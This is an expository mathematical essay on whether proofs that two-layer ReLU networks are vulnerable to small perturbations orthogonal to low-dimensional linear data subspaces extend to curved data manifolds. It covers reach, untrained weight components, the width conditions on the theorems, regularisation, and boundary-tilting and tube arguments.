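# Off-manifold adversarial perturbations: do the guarantees for linear subspaces extend to curved data manifolds?

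## The question and the geometry behind it

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a neural network assigns it the wrong class, although a person would still give it the right one. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines the attack on an input x with correct class c* as finding a perturbation δ that meets two conditions: the network's most probable class for x + δ is not c*, and the size of δ, in some chosen norm, is below a small budget ε. Researchers have known of such perturbations since 2013 and have since built networks that resist them better, but none comes close to the robustness of human vision.

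In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) described an "adversarial examples paradox": a good classifier separates the classes well, yet almost every image is very close to one that the classifier assigns to a different class. Their proposed resolution starts from the observation that real data fill only a thin part of the input space. A 28 × 28 greyscale image has 784 pixel values, and nearly all settings of those values look like static. A perturbation can therefore move an image of a digit out of the region containing such images and into a region where the classifier had no training examples.

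Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, singled out the strangest case. Suppose all data lie in a linear subspace P, and take a perturbation z orthogonal to P. For any other data point x′, Pythagoras gives

‖x + z − x′‖² = ‖x − x′‖² + ‖z‖².

So the perturbed input is farther than the original from every real example, including those of the other class. A short z of this kind can still flip the network's label. There is a proof that it does for two-layer networks and data in a linear subspace, under conditions on the network's width and activity. The paper containing that proof also raises the question of what happens when the data lie on a curved manifold. As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation for general manifolds.

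### A circle in three-dimensional space

The data manifold M is the smooth set on which the data are assumed to lie. Near each point, it looks like flat space of some dimension q, called its intrinsic dimension. The number of input coordinates, d, is the ambient dimension, and the difference d − q is the codimension. For a single digit class in the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, the ambient dimension is 784, and *Representation Learning via Manifold Flattening and Reconstruction* (Psenka, Pai and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates of 12 to 14 for the intrinsic dimension. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) models each class as its own manifold and uses "data manifold" for their union, so the data manifold can have separate pieces.

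A circle of radius R in three-dimensional space is enough to show the geometry. Its points are (R cos θ, R sin θ, 0). Its intrinsic dimension is 1, because a single angle fixes each point, and the ambient dimension is 3, so the codimension is 2. Points on the right half are labeled +1 and points on the left half are labeled −1.

At the circle's rightmost point, A = (R, 0, 0), the tangent space is the line in the direction (0, 1, 0). The normal space is the plane orthogonal to that line, spanned by the radial direction (1, 0, 0) and the vertical direction (0, 0, 1). An on-manifold perturbation moves A along the circle, while an off-manifold perturbation moves it off the circle. The off-manifold perturbations considered here are along the normal space.

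Vertical and radial steps are both normal at A, but a vertical step increases the distance to every point of the circle, as in the linear case, while an inward radial step does not. After an inward step of length t, the squared distance to the data point at angle θ changes by t² − 2Rt(1 − cos θ), which is negative for most of the circle when t is small. This is elementary geometry, not a published result. With t equal to a tenth of the radius, the perturbed point is closer to every data point more than about 18 degrees away, including all of the other class. The opening puzzle, as worded, is therefore about flat data, since a normal perturbation on a curved manifold may well move towards the other class.

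A weaker version still holds, but it depends on the reach of M. *Lower bounds for the reach and applications* (Platt and Sánchez Galán, 2025), following Herbert Federer, defines the reach as the largest number τ such that every point within distance τ of M has exactly one nearest point on M. If a perturbation moves A by less than τ along a normal direction, the data point nearest to the perturbed point is still A. For the circle, τ is the radius R. At the centre, every point of the circle is equally near. Beyond the centre, the nearest data point is the one opposite A, which has the opposite label, so a network that changed its label there would arguably be right.

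The reach τ can be small because of curvature or because of a bottleneck. A point that moves along M at unit speed, as straight as M allows, has acceleration normal to M, and the minimal radius of curvature ρ is one over the largest such acceleration. (Psenka and colleagues call a manifold flat when this normal acceleration is zero everywhere.) A bottleneck is a pair of distinct points of M whose connecting segment is normal to M at both ends, and η is half the length of the shortest such segment. A theorem in *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* (2017), by Aamari and colleagues, gives τ = min{η, ρ} for compact manifolds. On the circle, η and ρ both equal R. On a large horseshoe whose ends nearly touch, the curvature is mild and the bottleneck determines the reach. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use "reach" for a different quantity, the distance from M to a chosen set such as a decision boundary.

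The last notion is the linear span, the smallest linear subspace that contains all the data. The circle spans the horizontal plane, which leaves ℓ = 1 direction orthogonal to all the data, the vertical one, although the codimension is 2. Bending the circle slightly, like the rim of a potato crisp, moves its points to (R cos θ, R sin θ, a cos 2θ). The curve still has intrinsic dimension 1 and codimension 2, but for any nonzero a, however small, it spans three-dimensional space and ℓ drops to 0. A low intrinsic dimension therefore guarantees many normal directions at each point, but not that any direction is orthogonal to all the data.

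### The network and its training

The network in the 2023 paper is about as simple as a neural network gets:

N(x) = Σ u_i σ(w_i · x), with the sum over i = 1, …, m.

Each of the m neurons takes the inner product of the input x with its weight vector w_i, and the ReLU function σ(z) = max(z, 0) replaces negative results with zero. The network's output N(x) is the sum of the neurons' outputs weighted by the numbers u_i, and its sign is the predicted label, +1 or −1. The network has no bias terms. Before training, each w_i is a random Gaussian vector whose coordinates have variance 1/d, and each u_i is 1/√m or −1/√m with equal probability.

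The input gradient tells how N(x) responds to a small change of x. Only neurons with w_i · x > 0 are active, and they alone contribute:

∇N(x) = Σ u_i w_i, with the sum over active neurons i.

The normal gradient is the component of this vector in the normal space at x. As long as no neuron switches on or off, N is linear in the perturbation, so a large normal gradient suggests that a short normal step could change the sign of N(x). However, Melamed and colleagues warn that a large gradient does not guarantee an adversarial perturbation, since the set of active neurons may change along the way.

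Training uses r labelled points (x_j, y_j) and the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−q)) with q = y_j N(x_j), which is small when the network gives the correct label with a wide margin. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the total loss. In the 2023 setting it moves only the w_i and leaves the u_i alone. Differentiating the loss gives the update for one neuron with step size s:

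w_i ← w_i + s u_i Σ_j c_ij y_j x_j,

where c_ij = 1/(1 + e^(y_j N(x_j))) if neuron i is active at x_j, and 0 otherwise.

Because the update formula ends in x_j, every update is a weighted sum of training points and lies in their linear span. If the data lie on the flat circle, the third coordinate of every update is zero, so the third coordinate of every w_i keeps its random starting value. This coordinate is the untrained weight component. At A, the vertical part of the normal gradient is a sum of these random values, while training has changed the radial part. The published theorems for linear subspaces rely on these untrained values.

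### What the open problem asks

Melamed and colleagues close their paper with a question they call informal, Open Problem 7.1. Let M be a manifold and 𝒟 a distribution over labeled data points in M × {±1}. Let N be a network from ℝ^d to ℝ trained on a dataset sampled from 𝒟, and let x₀ be a point of M. Under what conditions on M, 𝒟 and N does a small adversarial perturbation exist in the direction of (T_{x₀}M)^⊥, the space orthogonal to the tangent space of M at x₀?

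The problem asks for conditions, so a single example of a curved manifold with or without such perturbations would not settle it. It does not fix the architecture or the training method, or specify whether the conditions should cover every x₀ or most of them. "Small" also needs a scale. In the linear case, the perturbation is measured against the length of x₀, which is of order √d when each coordinate has ordinary size. On a curved manifold, the reach is a second natural scale, because past it the perturbed point may have a different nearest data point, and a changed label may no longer be an error.

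According to the paper, its result is the special case in which T_xM = T_{x′}M for all x and x′ in M. On a linear subspace P, the tangent space at every point is P itself, so the normal space is P^⊥ everywhere. A direction is therefore normal at x₀ exactly when it is orthogonal to every data point, which is not true of manifolds in general. This matters because the open problem is about directions normal at x₀, while orthogonality to every data point is what keeps gradient descent from changing the weights' components in that direction.

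On the circle, a direction that is normal at one point can be tangent at another, because the tangent line turns as θ grows. The radial direction at A, (1, 0, 0), is normal there but tangent a quarter of the way round, at (0, R, 0). Data near that second point have first coordinates of both signs, and training on them moves the weights along (1, 0, 0), the direction an attacker at A would use to leave the manifold. It is not obvious whether this training makes the network safer or more fragile at A. The vertical direction is normal everywhere and behaves as in the flat case.

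The 2023 theorems therefore already cover some curved data, since they require only that the data lie in a linear subspace, not that they fill it. If the same circle lies in the first two coordinates of a 784-dimensional space, the other 782 directions are orthogonal to all the data and remain untrained. The hard cases are manifolds like the bent rim, which leave few or no such directions, and perturbations that are normal to M but lie inside its linear span.

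### Whether data lie near a manifold at all

Whether a theorem that assumes a flat manifold still holds for a curved one is a mathematical question. It is easily confused with the empirical question of whether real images or texts lie near a low-dimensional manifold, but the answer to the mathematical question would be the same even if no real dataset did.

The factual question is itself hard to settle, because without further conditions the hypothesis excludes very little. Liu, Li and Li (2026), in *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds*, proved that for any finite set of points with any distances between them, and any tolerance ε > 0, some smooth closed surface in three-dimensional space contains a copy of the set in which distances along the surface match the given ones up to a factor of 1 + ε. The surface may need very many handles. Their theorem concerns distances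 along the surface, but something similar holds for positions in the input space, where a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points if there is no limit on how sharply it bends.

A testable hypothesis therefore has to limit the geometry. *Testing Algebraic Complete Intersections* (2026) describes a procedure by Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan that tests for manifolds of fixed dimension, with volume bounded from above and reach bounded from below. However, Koulakis and Seibold (2026) note in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* that curvature and reach are rarely observable in realistic data, so they built artificial image families for which both can be computed.

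The available evidence on the manifold hypothesis differs by the kind of data. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports work by Brown and colleagues in which common image datasets fit a union of separate manifolds better than a single one, with a dimension that varies from class to class. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) uses a statistical test to reject the hypothesis for language models' token embeddings, the vectors that represent pieces of words. It also notes that popular manifold-learning algorithms will fit some smooth structure to any data without indicating when none is there, which is a reason for caution about the positive results.

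A theorem whose conditions involve the reach is hard to apply to data whose reach nobody can measure. This affects how useful an extension of the linear theorems would be, but not whether they extend.

### Three views

On the mathematical question the literature suggests three positions.

The first idea is that low-dimensional data make networks vulnerable whatever the manifold's shape, because a high codimension leaves many directions in which the decision boundary can pass close to the data. This idea goes back to Tanay and Griffin and to Khoury and Hadfield-Menell.

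The second point is that vulnerability to off-manifold perturbations depends on training, not on dimension alone. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) point out in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that if training runs to convergence, the weight components orthogonal to the data become negligible relative to the rest. They also argue, however, that a dimension gap does harm in another way.

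The third is that sorting perturbations into on-manifold and normal ones misses part of the risk. In *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) constructed classifiers whose on-manifold risk is zero and whose normal risk tends to zero, even though an attacker who can perturb points in any direction succeeds at every point.

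## What is proved when the data lie on a linear subspace

Melamed and colleagues assume that every training point lies in a linear subspace P of dimension d − ℓ, which leaves ℓ directions orthogonal to all the data. The network and its random starting weights are those described above. The first-layer weights are Gaussian with variance 1/d, which they call standard Kaiming initialisation. To simplify the analysis, they start all the output weights at the same size instead of using the usual Gaussian values. Their theorems hold for both gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent, which uses only part of the data at each step.

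Apart from requiring the data to lie on the subspace P, the theorems assume almost nothing about the data. P may contain any number of training points, in any arrangement and with any labels, and the theorems apply to any x₀ in P, whether or not it was a training point. Because they assume so little, their bounds contain quantities that depend on the trained network, such as the number of active neurons at x₀ and the output N(x₀). The assumptions do not keep these quantities in a favourable range.

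### The weights that training leaves alone

Suppose one pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image. Since every update to a neuron's weights is a weighted sum of training images, the weight connecting that pixel to the neuron keeps its random initial value. If someone brightens the pixel after training, the neuron's input changes by an amount that depends on this random value.

The same holds for any direction orthogonal to P, as it did for the vertical direction of the flat circle. The untrained weight component of neuron i, written ŵ_i, is the projection of w_i onto P^⊥, the space orthogonal to P. Training does not change its size, although its share of the weight vector falls if the trained part grows.

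The argument requires training without regularisation and updates that lie in the span of the data. Plain and stochastic gradient descent produce such updates, but an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each coordinate separately, can produce updates outside the span. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) contains a similar decomposition for data built from a fixed set of feature vectors. In that setting, each neuron's weight vector is, at every step of training, a combination of the features plus the part of its initial value orthogonal to them.

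This observation is useful in proofs because a Gaussian vector has the same distribution in every rotated coordinate system. We can therefore rotate the input space so that the first d − ℓ coordinate axes span P. Every data point is then zero in the remaining ℓ coordinates, so the general case reduces to the black-pixel example with ℓ black pixels.

The other fact is that the untrained components ŵ_i are still random after training. For any x in P the product ŵ_i · x is zero, so during training the ŵ_i have no influence on the outputs, the loss or the set of active neurons. The trained parts of the weights may depend on the data in complicated ways, but they are independent of the ŵ_i. Even conditional on which neurons are active at x₀, the ŵ_i remain independent Gaussian vectors with variance 1/d in each of ℓ coordinates. The proofs would fail without this independence. If training tended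 to switch off the neurons with large ŵ_i, for example, the ŵ_i of the neurons left active would no longer be typical Gaussian vectors.

### A lower bound on the normal gradient

At a point x₀ in P with k active neurons, the normal gradient is the sum of u_i ŵ_i over those neurons. Each term is a Gaussian vector with variance 1/(md) per coordinate, so their sum has variance k/(md) per coordinate. Over ℓ coordinates, its expected squared length is kℓ/(md). The squared length of a Gaussian vector in many dimensions rarely strays far from its mean, and a standard inequality bounds the probability that it falls below half the mean by e^(−ℓ/16). This gives Theorem 4.1: with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the initial weights,

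‖normal gradient at x₀‖ ≥ √(kℓ / (2md)).

The bound depends on k/m, the fraction of neurons that are active, and ℓ/d, the fraction of directions that are orthogonal to the data. If both are one half, the bound is √(1/8), or about 0.35, while the typical length is √(1/4) = 0.5. With d = 784 and ℓ = 392, the probability that the length falls below 0.35 is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

Consider an input x₀ with 784 coordinates of size about 1, so that its length is about 28, and suppose that N(x₀) = 1 and the normal gradient has length 0.35. If the network were exactly linear around x₀, a step of length 1/0.35 ≈ 2.9 against this gradient, about a tenth of the input's length, would bring the output to zero.

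For the flat circle in three-dimensional space, ℓ is 1 and the theorem guarantees almost nothing, since it allows a failure probability of up to e^(−1/16), or 94 percent. Placing the same circle in a 784-dimensional space changes only the number of unused coordinates, which raises ℓ to 782. With half the neurons active, the bound is then about 0.5 and fails with probability below 10⁻²¹.

Theorem 4.1 does not guarantee that many neurons are active. If training left only a few active at x₀, the bound would be close to zero. An argument that is not in the paper partly addresses this. Because the network has no biases, a neuron that is inactive at x₀ is active at −x₀, so at least one of the two points has at least half of all neurons active. For a particular x₀, however, k/m still has to be measured.

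### A perturbation that changes the label

A large gradient at x₀ gives the output's rate of change only until the input moves far enough to switch a neuron on or off. The proof of Theorem 5.1 therefore constructs a perturbation and tracks its effect on every neuron.

Call a neuron positive if its output weight u_i is positive, and negative if u_i is negative. Suppose N(x₀) > 0. An attacker who wants to lower the output should raise the inputs of the negative neurons and lower the inputs of the positive ones. Melamed and colleagues use the direction

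v = Σ ŵ_i over negative neurons − Σ ŵ_i over positive neurons,

and the perturbation z = αv for a suitable α > 0. If N(x₀) < 0, the perturbation is −αv.

Adding z to x₀ changes the input of neuron i by α(ŵ_i · v). For a negative neuron, ŵ_i · v equals ‖ŵ_i‖², which is about ℓ/d, plus the inner product of ŵ_i with the signed sum of the other m − 1 untrained components. This inner product can have either sign, but its typical size is only √(ℓm)/d because the vectors are independent. When ℓ is sufficiently larger than m, ‖ŵ_i‖² dominates and the input of every negative neuron rises. For a positive neuron the dominant term is −‖ŵ_i‖², so its input falls.

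The active negative neurons then lower the output by a predictable amount. The output may fall further if inactive negative neurons switch on, or if active positive neurons weaken or switch off. Inactive positive neurons stay inactive. The proof relies only on the decrease from the active negative neurons, because without more assumptions nobody knows how far the other neurons are from switching.

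Let k_y be the number of active neurons whose output weight opposes the current label. For N(x₀) > 0, these are the active negative neurons. With α = 8√m · d · |N(x₀)| / (ℓ k_y), their contribution changes the output by at least 2|N(x₀)| in the required direction, which is enough to reverse its sign. Theorem 5.1 then reads as follows. If ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), with the natural logarithm, the perturbation z changes the label and satisfies

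‖z‖ ≤ 8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m / k_y) · √(d / ℓ)

with probability at least 1 − 5(m e^(−ℓ/16) + d^(−1/2)). When ℓ/d and k_y/m are constant fractions, the perturbation is at most a constant times the output.

This perturbation uses every neuron, whereas the normal gradient is a sum over active neurons only. A step against the gradient would change an inactive neuron's input only through inner products with other neurons' weights, and these products have random signs. An inactive positive neuron just below its threshold might therefore switch on and push the output back up. Because v includes every neuron's own ŵ_i, it controls the direction of the change for inactive neurons as well. A short calculation, not in the paper, gives √(k/m) as the approximate cosine of the angle between v and the negative of the normal gradient, so the two directions are about 45 degrees apart when half the neurons are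 active.

The direction v does not depend on x₀, although the sign and length of the perturbation do, so the same direction works for every point of P at which k_y is not zero. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, had already noted that a similar sum over all neurons gives a universal perturbation for untrained ReLU networks. In the trained network, the ŵ_i never change, so anyone who knew P and the initial weights could compute v before training began, without seeing any labels.

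### How narrow the network has to be

The condition ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d) keeps the inner products between different neurons from outweighing ‖ŵ_i‖². It is very strict at ordinary input sizes. To show that low-dimensional data are realistic, Melamed and colleagues report that 153 principal components account for 95 percent of the variance of MNIST. If the digits lay exactly in that 153-dimensional subspace, then d = 784 and ℓ = 631. The condition would hold for a network with 3 neurons, where the right side is about 567, but fail for one with 4, where it is about 906.

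So the theorem allows a width of at most 3 neurons. No other choice of subspace would help, because 906 exceeds 784, the total number of coordinates. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs with 3,072 input coordinates, 216 components account for 95 percent of the variance, and the same calculation gives a maximum width of 8 neurons.

The constant 32 is not the main problem. The proof needs only a constant of 8 to ensure that the neurons' inputs move in the right direction, but even with that constant the MNIST case allows only 8 neurons. Real images also have some variance outside the subspace, so training would change the corresponding weights at least slightly.

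The size bound is also weak at width 3. If one opposing neuron is active, the bound is about 38 times |N(x₀)|, so for an input of length 28 it guarantees a perturbation shorter than the input only when |N(x₀)| is below about 0.74.

The theorem works as intended on a larger input. Suppose greyscale images of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, so d = 1,000,000, lie in a subspace of half that dimension, so ℓ = 500,000. For a network with m = 500 neurons, the condition requires ℓ to be at least 32 × 499 × log(2.5 × 10¹¹), which is about 419,000, so it holds. Suppose also that N(x₀) = 1, half the neurons have negative output weights, and half of those are active, so k_y = 125. If the coordinates of x₀ have size about 1, its length is about 1,000.

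The scaling factor is then α ≈ 2.86. In the favourable event the proof relies on, ‖ŵ_i‖² is at least 0.25 for every neuron, and the inner product with the other neurons' signed sum is at most about 0.114. The input of each active negative neuron therefore rises by at least 2.86 × (0.25 − 0.114), or about 0.39. Each of these 125 neurons has output weight −1/√500, so together they lower the output by at least 2.17. The output falls from 1 to at most −1.17, so the label changes.

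This perturbation has length at most 8√2 × 1 × 4 × √2 = 64, or 6.4 percent of the length of the image. The failure probability is at most 5 × (500 e^(−31,250) + 0.001), about half a percent. If the network were linear, a step of length 2 should be enough to change the label, given the typical normal gradient of 0.5. The guaranteed length is 32 times as large because the proof leaves out most of the neurons that help and uses worst-case bounds for the rest.

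Melamed and colleagues describe the width condition as a technical limitation of their proof. This is plausible, because successive papers removed the width conditions from a related result about untrained networks with random weights. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved that a perturbation of roughly ‖x‖/√d usually changes the label such a network assigns, but it required each layer to be much narrower than the one before. Bubeck and colleagues dropped that requirement for wide two-layer networks, and *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) dropped it for deeper ones, but both results still had an upper limit on the width. *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2023) removed that limit. *Most Convolutional Networks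 Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) obtained the same order of perturbation for random convolutional networks with smooth activations.

Much of this work relies on the observation that a wide random network is nearly linear over distances much shorter than ‖x‖, so its gradient hardly changes on the way to the decision boundary. A random linear function in d dimensions has a boundary at a distance of about ‖x‖/√d from x, and so do these networks. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether the near-linearity survives training.

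On a linear subspace, the network remains nearly linear in the normal directions, at least for some activation functions. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) studied the same setting with smooth activations whose slope never falls below a positive constant, such as a smoothed version of leaky ReLU. They assumed that the orthogonal directions make up a constant fraction of all directions and that the width is at least of the order of ℓ. The normal gradient then changes only negligibly over normal steps much shorter than √ℓ. They used this result to justify a way of choosing target classes for attacks, but it also implies that a normal step of about |N(x₀)| divided by the length of the normal gradient should change the label, if that step is short compared with √ℓ. The result covers wide networks, which Theorem 5.1 excludes, but it does not cover plain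 ReLU, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1.

### Why the outputs must stay small

Theorem 5.1 bounds the perturbation by a multiple of |N(x₀)|. If training drove the outputs up to the order of √d, the allowed perturbation would be as long as a typical input, and the theorem would no longer describe an adversarial example. Rescaling the input does not help because, without biases, doubling x₀ also doubles N(x₀). The relevant quantity is therefore the ratio |N(x₀)|/‖x₀‖.

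Melamed and colleagues therefore add a remark that the outputs at points on the margin are bounded by a power of log d. Once the network labels every training point correctly, its margin is the smallest value of y_j N(x_j) over the training set. The logistic loss log(1 + e^(−q)) has a derivative of size 1/(1 + e^q), which shrinks exponentially as the output q grows. At q = log²(d), the derivative is about d^(−log d), which is smaller than one over any polynomial in d. For d = 784, it is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. If the number of training steps is at most polynomial in d, training has in effect stopped by the time the margin reaches log²(d). Since √d eventually outgrows every power of log d, the perturbation becomes much shorter than the input.

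The dimension d may have to be very large before the bound falls below the length of the input, √d. In the example with a million pixels, log²(d) is about 191, and an output of that size would raise the bound from 64 to roughly 12,200, twelve times the length of the image. With the same proportions of active neurons and orthogonal directions, 64 log²(d) does not drop below √d until d reaches about 700 million. However, log²(d) is an upper limit on the output, and training usually stops when the output is far below it. In small demonstrations, Melamed and colleagues stopped training at margins of 0.1 or 0.3. For the million-pixel image, any output below about 15.6 gives a perturbation shorter than the input, and an output of 1 or 2 gives a short one.

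The remark is an informal estimate and covers only points on the margin. Other training points, and points of P outside the training set, may have larger outputs and so larger bounds. The number of points on the margin depends on the data and the network. Melamed and colleagues cite experiments by Vardi and colleagues in which more than 90 percent of points drawn uniformly from a sphere lay on the margin.

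### Smaller initial weights and L2 regularisation

If the fragility comes from random weights that training leaves in place, making those weights smaller should reduce it. Theorem 6.1 confirms this for the gradient. Let the initial weights have standard deviation β in each coordinate, where the standard choice is β = 1/√d. Then, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16),

‖normal gradient at x₀‖ ≤ β √(2kℓ / m).

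For general β, the lower bound in Theorem 4.1 becomes β√(kℓ/(2m)), so the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 2. With k/m = ℓ/d = 1/2 and standard initialisation, the normal gradient lies between 0.35 and 0.71. Reducing β to 1/(d√2) lowers it to at most 1/√d. For d = 784, the initial weights are then about 40 times smaller than usual, and the normal gradient is at most 0.036. If the output is 1, this suggests that a normal perturbation must be about as long as the input to change the label.

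A small gradient at x₀ is still weaker than a guarantee of robustness, since the gradient could grow as neurons switch on along the way. In the flat case a short argument, which is not in the paper, closes this gap. Adding z from P^⊥ changes the input of neuron i by ŵ_i · z, and ReLU never magnifies a change. The output therefore changes by at most the sum of |ŵ_i · z| over all neurons, divided by √m. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖z‖ times the largest singular value of the matrix whose rows are the ŵ_i. For a Gaussian matrix of m rows and ℓ columns with standard deviation β, that value is, with high probability, not much above β(√m + √ℓ). A normal perturbation that changes the label must therefore have a length of at least about

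|N(x₀)| / (β(√m + √ℓ)).

In the million-pixel example with standard initialisation, this comes to about 1.4. The shortest normal perturbation that changes the label is therefore between about 1.4 and 64 long, and the linear estimate of 2 lies near the lower end. With β = 1/(d√2) and the same output of 1, the minimum length rises to about 1,900, nearly twice the length of the image. Small initial weights therefore protect the network against every short perturbation in P^⊥ at every point of P with an output of that size, but they offer no such protection against perturbations within P.

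L2 regularisation reaches the same weights during training. It adds (λ/2) times the sum of the squared first-layer weights to the loss, and so adds λw_i to the gradient for neuron i. The data still contribute nothing in P^⊥, so with step size η each step simply multiplies ŵ_i by 1 − ηλ. (Here η is the step size, and has nothing to do with the width of a bottleneck.) After T steps, ŵ_i is (1 − ηλ)^T times its initial value, and Theorem 6.2 gives

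‖normal gradient at x₀‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)^T √(2kℓ / (md)),

again with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). For the normal gradient, this has the same effect as starting with weights smaller by the factor (1 − ηλ)^T. Within P the two methods differ, because regularisation also pulls on the trained part of the weights, and so can change the outputs and the set of active neurons.

The decay can be slow. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.01, each step shrinks the untrained components by one part in ten thousand. For d = 784, bringing the normal gradient below 1/√d requires (1 − ηλ)^T to be at most 1/√(2d), which takes about 36,800 steps. With weak regularisation and a short training run, most of the original random component remains.

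Melamed and colleagues illustrated both remedies with seven points spaced evenly along a line in the plane. They used a network of width 100, with biases, and trained both layers, so the experiment goes beyond the assumptions of the theorems. With PyTorch's default initialisation, the decision boundary passed close to the points in the direction orthogonal to the line. It moved much farther away when they either divided the initial weights by 3 or added L2 regularisation. A five-layer network behaved the same way. Since ℓ is only 1 here, the probability bounds guarantee almost nothing, so the experiment supports the mechanism but does not test the theorems. They also tried smaller initial weights on points from a sphere and on MNIST.

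Without regularisation, further training does not reduce the untrained component. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) gives an upper bound that depends on the norm of the initial weights and the number of training epochs, or passes through the data. According to that analysis, more epochs can improve accuracy on clean data while making the network less robust. On a linear subspace with L2 regularisation, however, more steps reduce the normal gradient, because each step shrinks the untrained weights.

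## The view that low-dimensional data make networks vulnerable whatever the manifold's shape

The subspace theorems rely on random weights that training never changes, but training on a curved manifold may leave no weights unchanged. An older argument doesn't depend on such weights. The training data lie on M, which has zero volume in the input space. A classifier can therefore label all of M correctly and still have a decision boundary very close to M, and no training point would reveal the problem. This argument doesn't require M to be flat, so those who accept it expect networks trained on curved data to be vulnerable too.

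### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin developed this idea in opposition to a 2014 explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues, who argued that tiny changes to many pixels add up, so a classifier that takes a weighted sum of pixels becomes fragile once there are enough of them. Tanay and Griffin replied that the weighted sum itself also grows with the number of pixels, so the relative effect of the perturbation stays the same. They enlarged images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a flat boundary, on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7 percent, and the perturbations needed to fool them were equally visible. On their account, the vulnerability comes from directions in which the data hardly vary, not from a large number of dimensions by itself.

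Take a flat boundary with weight vector c of length 1, and a direction z along which the data do not vary at all. Tilting the boundary means turning c towards z. If c leans towards z by an angle φ₁ before the tilt and φ₂ after it, and the bias is adjusted to match, then every data point's signed distance to the boundary is multiplied by

cos φ₂ / cos φ₁.

This factor is positive as long as both angles are below 90 degrees, so no data point changes its label. But it tends to zero as φ₂ approaches 90 degrees. A tilt from 9 to 81 degrees reduces every data point's distance from the boundary to about 16 percent of what it was, with no effect on accuracy. If the data vary slightly along z, the tilt changes a few labels. For normally distributed data whose variance along z is a millionth of the variance in the other relevant direction, the same tilt changes the labels of only 0.2 percent of points.

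So a badly tilted boundary exists whenever the data vary very little in some direction. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments on 3s and 7s, an SVM learned such a boundary by overfitting. They measured the angle between the SVM's weight vector and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. With strong regularisation, the angle was about 4 degrees. With weak regularisation, it rose to about 83 degrees because the SVM used directions of low variance to separate a few training images that were hard to separate otherwise.

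The SVM never tilted along directions in which the data had no variance, since that would not have helped it fit the data. This is nearly the reverse of the subspace theorems, where the network is vulnerable along those directions because it starts with random weights there, whereas a linear SVM has no random starting weights. Both mechanisms could operate in the same network, but evidence for one does not support the other.

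In an extreme case, Tanay and Griffin whitened the images before training, a standard step that rescales their principal components to equal variance. Rounding errors had left a trace of variance in components that should have had none, and whitening magnified it until those components dominated the weight vector. The resulting SVM had a test error of 1.5 percent, yet perturbations of length around 10⁻¹⁸ made it misclassify images.

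All of this mathematics concerns flat boundaries. Tanay and Griffin only hypothesised that deep networks suffer from a non-linear equivalent. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the hypothesis by conjecturing that adversarial training (training on perturbed examples) removes the tilt along directions of low variance. The idea also needs adjusting for a curved manifold M, which may have no single direction z in which all the data are nearly constant. Each small patch of M has such directions, the normal ones, but they turn from patch to patch. The boundary would therefore have to tilt differently at every point, which is impossible for a flat boundary and may or may not happen in a network.

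### Tubes around curved manifolds

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved theorems that allow M to be curved. They let an attacker move any point of M by at most ε, so a robust classifier must be correct everywhere within ε of M. These points form a tube, which has the full d dimensions even if M is only a curve. They argue that adversarial examples exist because it is much easier to be correct on M than in the whole tube.

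Khoury and Hadfield-Menell define the decision axis as the set of points whose nearest points on M belong to at least two classes. Let h be the distance from M to the decision axis. With two classes, h is half the gap between them. A robust classifier exists for any ε below h, because the decision axis is a suitable boundary.

They compare two ways of learning one. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point. Their ball-based learner is an idealised version of adversarial training: it labels everything within h of a training point correctly and may do anything at all elsewhere. Suppose every point of M is within δ of some training point. Their Theorem 3 guarantees that

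- the nearest-neighbour classifier is right in the whole tube if δ ≤ 2(h − ε);
- the ball-based learner is right in the whole tube if δ ≤ h − ε.

The proof uses only the triangle inequality, so it holds for M of any curvature and codimension. A point in the tube around one class is at least 2h − ε from every other class and at most ε + δ from a training point of its own class. Its nearest neighbour therefore has the right label if ε + δ ≤ 2h − ε, which is the condition on the nearest-neighbour classifier. The point falls inside one of the learner's balls if ε + δ ≤ h, which is the other condition.

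This generality is a problem for the view that the theorem is meant to support. The number of training points needed to cover M depends on M's size and intrinsic dimension, so adding unused input coordinates does not change it. With enough data, both methods are robust in any codimension. High codimension is therefore not sufficient for vulnerability, and any argument that it harms neural networks needs a premise about how networks learn.

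The theorem also requires a gap between the classes. On the earlier circle with one class on each half, the classes meet, so h is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing, even at point A, which is as far as possible from both meeting points.

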